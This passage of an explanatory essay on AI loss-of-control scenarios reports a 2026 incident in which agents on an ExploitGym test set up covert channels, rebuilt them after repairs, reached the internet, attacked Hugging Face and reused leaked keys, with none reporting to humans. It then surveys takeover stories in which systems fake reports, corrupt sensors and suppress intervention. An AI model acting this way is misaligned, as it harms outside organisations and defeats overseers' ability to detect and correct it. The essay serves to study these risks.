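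The incident shows that a large group of agents can do serious harm while each is trying to pass a test. The agents were competent throughout, so the attack was not a breakdown. It also had little in common with a takeover attempt, and it did not require any agent to want power beyond the end of its test.

### A disposition from training

Copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Developers want these qualities, but in this case they made the attack worse.

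The behaviour had started months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the same internal service asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later searched its training records and concluded that training had reinforced this improvised communication, probably because the model had learned from an official messaging tool that collaboration was useful. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents also probed the surrounding computer systems more often, since this sometimes earned a reward.

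OpenAI then accidentally ran something close to the test for telling habits from goals. After agents overloaded the internal service on 4 July, staff replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and blocked the weakness that agents had used to take control of it. When the tests restarted, agents had a new way to pass messages by 8 July, and they soon found another way to reach the internet. A fixed habit would have failed after those repairs, so the agents' success suggests that they were pursuing a goal, although only the narrow goal of passing the test. The evidence is ambiguous because the model had learned during training that the service could carry messages, so looking for a way to use it might itself have been a habit.

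The copies also had the same ideas independently. Agents on the board had so many messages to read that one of them set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, also invented the mailbox, and this time others copied it. By 13 July more than 19,000 messages had gone through mailboxes.

All the evidence concerns one company's models on one benchmark, in environments that shared a service. Five percent of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not confined to one model, but OpenAI made both models and may have trained them similarly. The kind of catastrophe Christiano described would need rival developers' systems to misbehave at about the same time, across hospitals, warehouses and armies. These systems make correlated mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but the July attack doesn't show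 whether they would join one another in this way.

### Who noticed and how it ended

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish, but does not name the attack's source. The company's later analysis, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attack, including an open model that helped it decipher what the agents had encrypted.

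OpenAI took longer, although one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the internal service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these as missed warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It discovered its part in the attack on 20 July, after an alert the day before about agents breaking into its internal systems. Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

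Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing to a human, but none that tried. Some thought it was not their task, and some saw no way to do it. One agent, worried about an exposed key, raised the alarm on the message board. Christiano's safeguard against a single misbehaving system is that other systems would oppose it or alert people. That safeguard was almost entirely absent here, where the agents were copies of two models from one company and had no reporting channel they could easily see.

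The attack had mostly ended before people intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as leading coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think an outside process probably shut the agents down. The number of messages about Hugging Face fell steeply. The interruption did much to stop the attack, though it may have been unrelated to it. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents took the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait.

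The trouble inside OpenAI went on for another week. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the internal service and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents was not enough, because other agents could still use what the earlier ones had learned. OpenAI then disabled the benchmark and, by 23 July, had shut down the jobs running on the family of models behind the attack.

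### Why a low rate does not mean low correlation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests, or about 8%. Comparing this rate with the 700 attackers out of 1,200 does not show that agents misbehave seven times as often when they can talk to each other.

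The figures don't support that comparison. The 1,200 includes only agents that had found the message board and were therefore already misbehaving, whereas AISI counted all its runs. Counting all of OpenAI's agents would give a few percent, lower than AISI's figure. The two organisations also tested different models on different tasks, and an impossible task or a longer time limit can change the rate a great deal. AISI's agents may also have been able to communicate with one another, since Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

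A rate is also little help in judging correlation, as the example of 1,000 systems with a shared flaw showed. AISI's result is consistent with agents failing separately, but only repeated batches of runs could show whether they do. The best evidence of correlation in the Hugging Face attack is the jump from 20% to more than 90% after a single discovery, rather than the total of 700.

### Experiments on groups of agents

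In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, they paired copies at random and asked both to choose a name from a list, with a reward if the names matched. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds and couldn't see the rest of the group, but the groups still settled on a single name. Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when a copy tested alone showed no preference, and a large enough committed minority could overturn an established name.

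The names were harmless and the experimenters rewarded agreement, so the result is evidence about how conventions spread, not about misconduct. Still, it means a developer who tests copies one at a time could miss what they will do as a group. The mailboxes on the July message board spread in much the same way.

Agents can also reach a harmful result together without talking. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on language models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went.

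Instructions seem to affect hacking too. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. When OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. If the figure holds up, changing the instructions and software that all the copies share can make them all much safer or much more dangerous at once.

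A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven if each agent decided independently, but the agents in July did not. Seven agents might never have found one another or got into Hugging Face, so the reduction might have prevented the attack altogether. But a single agent started the main message board, and the agent that found the credentials was also the first to read files on the server.

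## Accounts in which control is lost without a sudden breakdown

The attack on Hugging Face set off alerts, exposed stolen credentials and left thousands of messages for investigators to read. Since 2019, several writers have described ways of losing control that would leave much less evidence. In their accounts, factories keep running and goods keep arriving while people gradually lose the power to decide what this production is for. In most of these accounts, the catastrophe can start without a war, disaster or cyberattack.

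### Systems that keep the reports good

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how the problem of proxies from the first half of his 2019 essay could end. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the training target itself.

The story is set during an economic boom. Machine learning runs the factories, designs the robots and chooses the investments. People can no longer judge a factory design or a battle plan on its merits, so they judge by results. Their account balances rise, the products sell, and their cities survive in war games.

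At first the systems cheat in ways that people catch. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can tamper with the communications that would have revealed its fall. Developers respond to each problem by adding more checks. If an audit proves wrong, training uses the corrected figures and adds a heavy penalty. Satellites confirm what is happening in the city. The systems learn that frauds score badly if someone eventually discovers them, so they stop committing that kind.

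For years these repairs work, because the easiest way to avoid a bad report is to avoid the harm. But machines gradually take over building the sensors, running the communications and auditing the auditors, and people lose the ability to check the reports long before the end. Eventually it becomes easier to control the reports than to prevent the harm. The systems corrupt the sensors, seize data centres, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anybody who tries to intervene. This ending is sudden, but no shock sets it off and nothing malfunctions.

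Christiano gives two reasons why people don't shut down the automated economy earlier. A country that did so would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals did the same. People also lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. They can train an auditing system to be more sceptical, but it then always reports a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms they understand.

In this story, the correlation is in the systems' goals. Readers asked Christiano why systems built by competing firms would all end up on the same side. He answered that they would compete constantly, as the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But many of them would prefer a world in which people are deluded, so they would tend to bring it about, with or without explicit coordination. This partly answers Carlsmith's question about how AI systems with different goals would share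 the gains of a takeover, since there may be little to divide if the same false reports satisfy all of them.

A security system could presumably earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that the plan would have to avoid looking clearly bad to people even after other systems had pointed out every catch. It might depend on machinery whose behaviour people can't follow and lack the resources to simulate. He acknowledged that this made the story more pessimistic than his default view.

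He did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He was sceptical that society would be so competent and unified. In another likely family of stories, AI systems commit fraud and theft openly much earlier, and the systems for correcting them collapse along with everything else.

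### Competition that continues whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues that the cause lies outside the individual systems. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story called the Production Web. Several technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading mostly with one another, until together they can run without outside inputs.

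Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Meanwhile people receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it very hard to bring a legal case against the firms, because competition cases depend mainly on showing that consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and everybody depends on them. The firms then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

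Critch then tells variations of the story that all end the same way. In one, software engineering is automated before management. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. He calls a process like this *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

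His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one friend away from the restaurant. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a single company's AI might achieve little, because other companies would take over its role.

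A simple growth calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose, for illustration, that automated firms produce 10% of output and grow by 20% a year, while more cautious firms produce the other 90% and grow by 3%. After 20 years the automated firms produce about 70% of output, and after 30 years about 92%, even if no cautious firm ever changes its policy. The common cause in this account is the market that all the firms face, so using a wider variety of AI models would not remove it.

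However, the growth rates don't explain why the automated firms would harm anybody. A firm whose AI does exactly what its shareholders want can automate completely, trade with the other firms and produce as efficiently as any of them, then spend the proceeds on the shareholders. Competition alone doesn't make it poison their water. The Production Web therefore also needs misaligned systems. Critch's companies nominally maximise production, but their real objectives came from early training and are opaque.

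Competition could still hurt people if it punished firms for looking after them. A firm that pays a fifth of its profits to shareholders will usually grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything. Whether this matters depends on who can buy the fast-growing firm, tax it or vote to regulate it. Competition doesn't always lower standards, and Critch cites research on industries in which firms competed to raise them or settled on middling ones.

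He recommends building AI that strongly prefers not to push people aside, and easing competitive pressure through ways of doing business that reward cooperation more. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how much of that pressure a given industry can tolerate.

### Small harms that wear down resilience

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The accumulative account includes a shock, like Christiano's 2019 cascade, but leaves out the influence-seeking systems.

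Her worked example, "The perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda and fake recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked fridges, mirrors and other connected devices to attack power grids and communication networks. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Citizens censor themselves because they might be under surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs have not appeared in large numbers.

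None of these problems would end civilisation by itself, and governments could respond to each one separately. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger comes from them making one another worse. For example, a state that increases surveillance provokes resistance, then uses the resistance to justify more surveillance. People who no longer trust any recording are harder to warn about an attack on the power grid, and impoverished people have fewer reserves to get through one. Once the economy, politics and military affairs are fragile enough, a modest disturbance can spread through all three.

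The cascade model helps explain why such a decline might go unnoticed. Cascades stay small on average until R, the number of further failures each failure causes, comes close to 1. Harms could therefore push R up for years while people dismissed slightly larger accidents as bad luck. Officials watching the size of ordinary accidents would see most of the change only at the end.

The hypothesis depends heavily on whether harms build up faster than people repair them. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and draws risk as a zigzag that climbs overall, but she gives it no units or dates. The 40% job loss in the MISTER scenario is part of a thought experiment, not a forecast. Societies have recovered from some of these harms before. Many recovered from the mass unemployment of the 1930s, though that took years and in some countries followed the collapse of democracy.

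Her account also brings researchers who worry about extinction closer to those who work on discrimination, privacy or disinformation. If ordinary harms weaken society's defences, reducing those harms also reduces existential risk, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control with no trigger, no collapse and no AI system that disobeys. They apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions, and call an economy or a government aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

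1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't function without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
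4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, and particularly if they drift together, people may no longer be able to command resources or influence events. Eventually they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most original part of the argument. Coffee reaches a customer in a rich country because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas each want to earn a living, and the customer can pay because she has a job too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer receive the wages that now let them guide production through their spending.

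States have depended on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more. An automated army would remove another restraint, the possibility that soldiers refuse. The danger here is that the machines would obey every order, whereas in Christiano's 2019 essay they ignore the generals' orders.

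Culture has also had a natural limit, because an idea that ruins the community that believes in it tends to disappear along with its believers. If AI systems can create and spread ideas for one another, a harmful idea no longer needs a healthy human community to survive. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became part of later training data, and models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, easily slip into similar behaviour. This is weak evidence of a culture escaping human selection, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating.

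Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if output grew tenfold and the share people controlled fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as much as before but only a minor influence on the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

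The paper gives three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state will correct one another. First, their influence on each other can be harmful as easily as helpful, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Second, a correction can move the problem elsewhere. A government that taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs protects their incomes, but leaves them reliant on a state that no longer depends on them. Third, all three have similar incentives to replace people with AI, since companies want cheaper work, governments want an advantage over rivals, and lonely people want patient companions.

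The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that people have influence mainly because institutions need them. Pensioners do comparatively little paid work, yet they are a powerful voting group in many democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil in the 1960s, and it has stayed responsive to voters despite its oil income. These cases suggest that deliberate influence, such as voting, can survive the loss of economic leverage, at least for some groups and for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway still needs its people. Observation can't settle this yet, because no country has ever been able to do without human labour.

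### How the meaning of correlation changes

Most stories about AI taking control differ in three features: whether AI progress jumps suddenly or continues gradually, whether one system or many end up in control, and the kind of misalignment. In *outer misalignment*, the training target is wrong and the systems pursue it. In *inner misalignment*, they acquire some other goal during training. The table compares Christiano's and Critch's stories on these features with the older story of a single superintelligence, and extends the comparison to the two more recent accounts.

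| Account | AI progress | Systems in control | Misalignment | Trigger | What the failures have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | None beyond the jump in capability | There is only one system |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Gradual | Many | Outer | None | Targets that are easy to measure |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Gradual | Many | Inner | Usually a shock | The same shock and the same change in incentives |
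| Systems that keep the reports good | Gradual | Many | Outer | None | Most of them benefit if people see only good news |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer, with a cruder target | None | The same competitive pressure |
| Accumulating harms | Gradual | None necessarily | Not required | A disturbance, perhaps a modest one | Harms that weaken the same society |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Many | Not required | None | Every institution needs people less |

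The two most recent accounts fit the scheme poorly because it was designed for stories about AI systems' goals. An AI that faithfully runs a company for its owner counts as aligned under the scheme, but in the gradual disempowerment account it adds to the problem.

Correlation also means something different in the accounts at the bottom of the table. In Part II it means that many machines fail in the same period, while in gradual disempowerment it means that several institutions drift in the same direction over decades, even though every machine works properly. Engineers could remove every flaw the models share without affecting the drift. A circuit breaker would have no failure to react to, and ten different AI models can replace a clerk just as thoroughly as one.

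The following numbers, which are illustrative and do not come from the paper, show how drift can spread between institutions. Suppose people begin with full influence, or 100 points, over each of the economy, culture and the state. Automation takes away 3 points a year in each. People win points back in one by using their influence over the other two, for instance by voting for labour laws, and with full influence they can win back up to 4 a year, which is enough to repair all the damage.

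Now suppose the pressure on the economy alone rises to 5 points a year. For 50 years, people lose 1 point a year there and nothing elsewhere, until their economic influence has halved. They are then too weak to protect culture and the state as well, and their influence over both starts to fall, although the pressure in those two areas never changed. If the pressure instead rises to 5 points in all three at once, people lose half their influence in about 28 years and the rest in only 13 more, because each loss leaves them less able to repair the next.

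The result depends on the assumption that people can repair an institution only from outside it. If shareholders could still correct companies and voters could still correct governments directly, the institutions would be less tightly linked. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think this direct influence will weaken too, but they don't estimate how quickly.

### How likely researchers thought these scenarios

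In August 2020, before any of the four later accounts appeared, researchers surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance for the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 people at organisations in the field, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible.

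| Scenario | Mean probability, given an AI existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% |
| A single superintelligence | 16% |
| Some other scenario | 25% |

The survey also covered war and deliberate misuse of AI. The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, lower than the means, and the median for "other" was 20%.

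These percentages are conditional on an AI existential catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% and agreed with the average respondent would give Part I about a 1.8% chance. The gap between 18% and 16% means very little. Depending on the question, answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

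The wording also makes Part I hard to interpret. Respondents read it as people permanently losing "some influence over the future" in cases where neither Part II nor the superintelligence scenario happened. That could cover anything from a mild loss to something close to gradual disempowerment. The definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anybody had built one in time. In the discussion under the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers agreed they should have made this clearer, said the scenarios overlapped, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

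The survey shows that specialists had stopped treating one superintelligent machine as the obvious danger. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for that scenario, though some may have done so only because they had come to expect a different catastrophe first. Most respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so the survey can't show what AI researchers in general believed.

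### Whether people would notice and turn back

Critics have complained that accounts of gradual loss of control are too vague to assess, because their writers assume that a world full of capable AI must go wrong, without setting out the steps or naming the factors that decide the outcome. If some factor is decisive, researchers should be able to measure it, for instance by testing the judgement of the most widely used AI services. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly complains that writing on catastrophic AI risk rarely traces a path from present systems to the disaster. Chin treats gradual loss of control as one of six risks that need such a path.

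Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of output, the share that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the most widely consumed media people still create. They concede there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people, but labour's share, long stable at about 60%, provides at least one test. If AI came to do most office work and that share barely moved, the economic part of the thesis would look much weaker. A large fall would support the early steps of the argument but not establish the later ones, since people with lower wages might still own company shares and win elections.

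Another objection is that AI may be better than people at managing complexity. Capable systems could coordinate supply chains, design sensible regulations and settle disputes, and the result might be much better than a world with people in charge. Inequality could rise without humanity as a whole losing control. This is a fair reply to accounts that treat complexity itself as the danger. It is less effective against the Production Web, where the firms are highly competent and the dispute is over whose interests they serve. Critics who make this objection generally accept that the systems would have to be aligned or under control.

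If AI is aligned, it might also help people see the danger. Suppose an owner tells an AI to run a company, obey the law and otherwise do as it likes. A good assistant would first forecast where that instruction leads, and only a very foolish owner would ignore an alarming answer. Others reply that some owners will always be foolish, and some will welcome the outcome. The critics respond that if a few careless people could ruin everything, the world would be so obviously fragile that sensible people would act, as they already do to limit the damage from cyberattacks.

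This argument works best when the person who receives the forecast can change the outcome. Suppose an honest AI tells the owner of a delivery company that if every company replaces its drivers, working people will lose most of their political influence within 20 years. The AI also forecasts that if only her company keeps its drivers, it will go bankrupt in three years and working people will lose their influence anyway. She now understands the problem and still has no reason to keep her drivers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that societies can drift even while each AI system follows its instructions.

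Aligned AI would therefore have to help people make agreements as well as forecasts. It might do this quite well, by finding terms that rival companies or governments could accept and by checking with little effort that everyone kept to them. Christiano thought that, given enough time, AI systems might solve alignment or help people move to a better international order. His story contains treaties of this sort, which keep people safe for years although nobody understands how they work. They eventually fail because the systems that enforce them are misaligned, so the story doesn't show that they would fail with aligned AI.

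Some writers doubt that the gradual period would last long enough for any of this to matter. *Paths to failure* (2023), which grew out of a project by Daniel O'Connell, Karl von Wendt and three others at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that a world of many competing AI systems would be unstable. On this view, if systems can keep improving themselves at different speeds, the fastest will eventually have nothing to gain from cooperating with the rest and will dominate them. This conclusion depends on one system pulling ahead before the others can copy its methods, buy more computing power or combine against it. If that happened, the gradual period would end in the older scenario of a single superintelligence, and people would face it with institutions that had already begun to ignore them.

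Without a dominant system, the difficulty is giving somebody enough power to enforce an agreement. To hold every company to a limit on automation, a government would have to know a great deal about them and be able to punish any that cheated. If it used AI for monitoring and policing, it would need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues want stronger human control over institutions as well as limits on the influence of AI, and they write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

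## How long the dangerous period lasts and whether warnings come first

People can stop a gradual loss of control only while they still have the power to act, and knowing that the process is slow doesn't tell us how long that will be. A country might spend ten years automating its ports. In the eighth year it might lose the ability to run them without AI, and it might discover this only in the twelfth, when a cyberattack forces it to try.

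### Three clocks

The example contains three different lengths of time:

- *Dependence time* runs from the first wide use of AI to the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed. For the ports it is eight years.
- *Collapse time* runs from a trigger, such as the cyberattack, to general failure. For the ports it might be an afternoon.
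- *Hidden time* runs from the point of no return to a result that everybody can see. For the ports it is four years.

Few of the accounts give dates, so the entries below are rough readings of the stories.

| Account | Dependence time | Collapse time | Hidden time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Hardly any | Short, because capability jumps | Hardly any |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Years, perhaps only a few | No collapse | Possibly long, since people may never agree that things went wrong |
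| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Years | Short, though Christiano gives no figure | Short after a cascade, longer if leaders merely find one day that nobody obeys them |
| Systems that keep the reports good | Years | Short, with no trigger | Probably long, because the reports still look good |
| Production Web | Years | No single collapse | Long, because cheap goods keep arriving |
| Accumulating harms | Years or decades | Short | Unclear, since society may weaken without anybody noticing |
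| Gradual disempowerment | Decades | No collapse | Possibly decades |

A warning is useful only if it comes during dependence time. A disaster after the point of no return would convince people that the danger was real, but they could no longer do much about it. Collapse time matters because it limits how much people can do once a failure starts. The Iberian grid failed in under half a minute, too fast for people to work out a response, so they have to prepare for a fast collapse years in advance.

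The time left before society depends on AI can also seem longer than it is. In his 2023 talk, Christiano pointed out that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. Growing from $1 billion to $1 trillion would take about ten years at that rate, and after seven years AI would still be producing only about an eighth of the final amount. Officials who concluded then from the economy that society did not yet depend on AI might be right, but they would have about three years before AI's impact reached $1 trillion.

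### What Christiano told Shulman

Part I of *What failure looks like* reads like a decline over generations. Replying to Carl Shulman's comments about how violently the story would end, Christiano said this impression was misleading, because to an onlooker the period "could be pretty brief". He expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosive growth driven by AI. Once people had lost control, he expected a robot takeover to follow in something like a year, depending on how early alignment went wrong.

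He illustrated this with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to capture its energy. If one exists in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He gave those two years so much space in the essay because they were people's last chance to change the outcome, a chance long gone by the time robot armies appear.

Christiano also distinguished calendar time from subjective time, meaning time as fast-thinking AI systems would experience it. If AI systems think 30 times as fast as people (an illustrative figure), they do 30 years of thinking in each calendar year. Their repairs to one another might hold up for a very long subjective time, while courts and parliaments complete a single session.

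Shulman described AI systems with enough military force to defeat a united humanity. Christiano expected failure earlier, soon after it first became possible, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He worried that Shulman's picture would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only delay failure.

A rough calculation shows how having fewer crises would postpone the failure without removing what makes it possible. Suppose that influence-seeking systems are already widespread. In the first five years of heavy automation, only a once-in-30-years disaster would be severe enough to trigger a catastrophe. In the next three years, society depends more on automation, and a once-in-five-years crisis is enough. The chance of catastrophe is then about 16% in the first five years and, if society gets through those, about 49% in the next three. Good diplomacy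 that halved the number of crises would cut these figures to about 8% and 27%. But if dependence kept growing, an ordinary bad year would eventually be enough.

Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the earlier damage, while people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which, for example, AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army. If Shulman is right, dependence time will probably end soon, in either recovery or near-total loss, and the decades of drift in the account of gradual disempowerment are unlikely.

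### Why people would keep deploying the systems

In accounts where AI capability jumps suddenly, people fail to respond because they have no time. Slow accounts need a different explanation, because in them people watch AI systems lie, steal or seize property for years and keep installing more of them.

Some slow accounts need stronger pressures than others to explain why people keep deploying AI despite warnings. Part I involves few visible disasters, so ordinary profit is enough to keep deployment going. In Christiano's 2021 story, people do see frauds and respond to each one, so they only have to prefer repairs to stopping. The Production Web needs much stronger pressure, because the signs that people are losing control are plain and nobody does much about them. Part II may need the most, since its small failures are alarming and include a police system that resists being decommissioned,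 which would be hard to mistake for a software bug.

The usual explanation is competitive pressure. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an AI system that has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, five times the profit. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $5 million, so it keeps the system. A warning that raised the estimated risk to 8% would not change its decision. The estimate would have to pass 10%, far above the level at which switching the system off would be better for society. And if a rival would take over the customers and run a similar system, switching it off might not make anybody safer.

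Governments can hold back from a useful but very dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where these might have given them a temporary advantage. But industrial countries kept burning more coal and oil after plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s.

AI would resemble nuclear weapons if people had already seen a smaller version of the disaster, if the harm followed quickly, and if those taking the risk knew the harm would fall on them too. With fossil fuels, the profit came at once, while most of the harm came later and to other people. The longer the danger from AI stays hidden, the more AI resembles fossil fuels. A cascade like the one in Part II would be quick and obvious enough to frighten governments into restraint, but only if a small one came before a large one.

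The longer people make the mistake of installing AI after its failures, the less capable it also has to be to take over. A system that started with no resources and provoked resistance immediately would have to outmatch everybody, while systems that already run factories, communications and drones need much less capability.

### How far short-term repairs work

Even without strong competitive pressure, people might keep deploying AI because their repairs seem to work. The danger doesn't simply rise as alignment gets harder.

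| How far short-term repairs work | What people see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| At every level of capability | Failures that stay fixed | People end up with safe systems |
| Up to some level of capability | Years of successful repairs, then a failure they cannot repair | Catastrophe, because people have handed over a great deal by then |
| Hardly at all | The same failures again and again while the systems are still weak | People probably slow down and look for a better method |

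The middle case is the worst because each successful repair gives people a reason to trust the systems with more. If a bank's AI accountant hides a loss, the bank might correct the AI's training and add an audit. After three such repairs and two years without a known incident, the bank lets AI run the audits as well. If a more capable accountant then learns to deceive the AI auditors, no one left at the bank could find out.

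Current methods probably belong in the middle row. Developers mostly train systems to produce results that look good to human judges, sometimes with AI helping the judges. This works as long as the judges can recognise a bad result, as they can at the start of Christiano's 2021 story. The methods that are easiest to repair may also produce the most useful AI, though nobody has shown this. If they do, ordinary commercial development would lead to the top row.

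The bottom row assumes, optimistically, that people would stop using systems that kept failing. If competition were fierce enough, they might not. An AI adviser might mislead a government into a ruinous policy, and the public might stop believing officials. Some autonomous weapons might then attack a city before the army destroyed them. Each disaster would be a warning, but it would also damage the institutions that had to act on it. By the time a takeover became possible, the systems would not need to be very capable, because the earlier accidents would already have weakened those institutions. The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes could have the same effect.

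### Whether small failures would give warning

In 2019, Christiano had raised the problem that catching small failures early may prevent medium-sized warnings. In the 2023 talk, he explained how training could add to it. Suppose an AI system disables a server to hide a mistake, and a person discovers this and gives it a low score. Training might teach the system not to tamper with servers, or it might teach it to tamper only when nobody will ever be able to give it a low score. Both lessons fit the low score equally well, and Christiano did not know which one training would favour.

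For this reason he thought it fairly likely that people would not see misbehaviour grow step by step from flattery to faked records to sabotage. A capable system would stop taking half-measures, because any that people discovered would be mistakes from its point of view.

An audience member asked Christiano whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea. He said this depended on what the systems wanted. Systems that wanted only to control their own computer for 30 seconds would produce many small, local failures, which would be excellent evidence. But developers would be tempted to use even a terrible failure as a training example of what not to do, and the systems might learn that if they do something bad, "it's got to be bigger".

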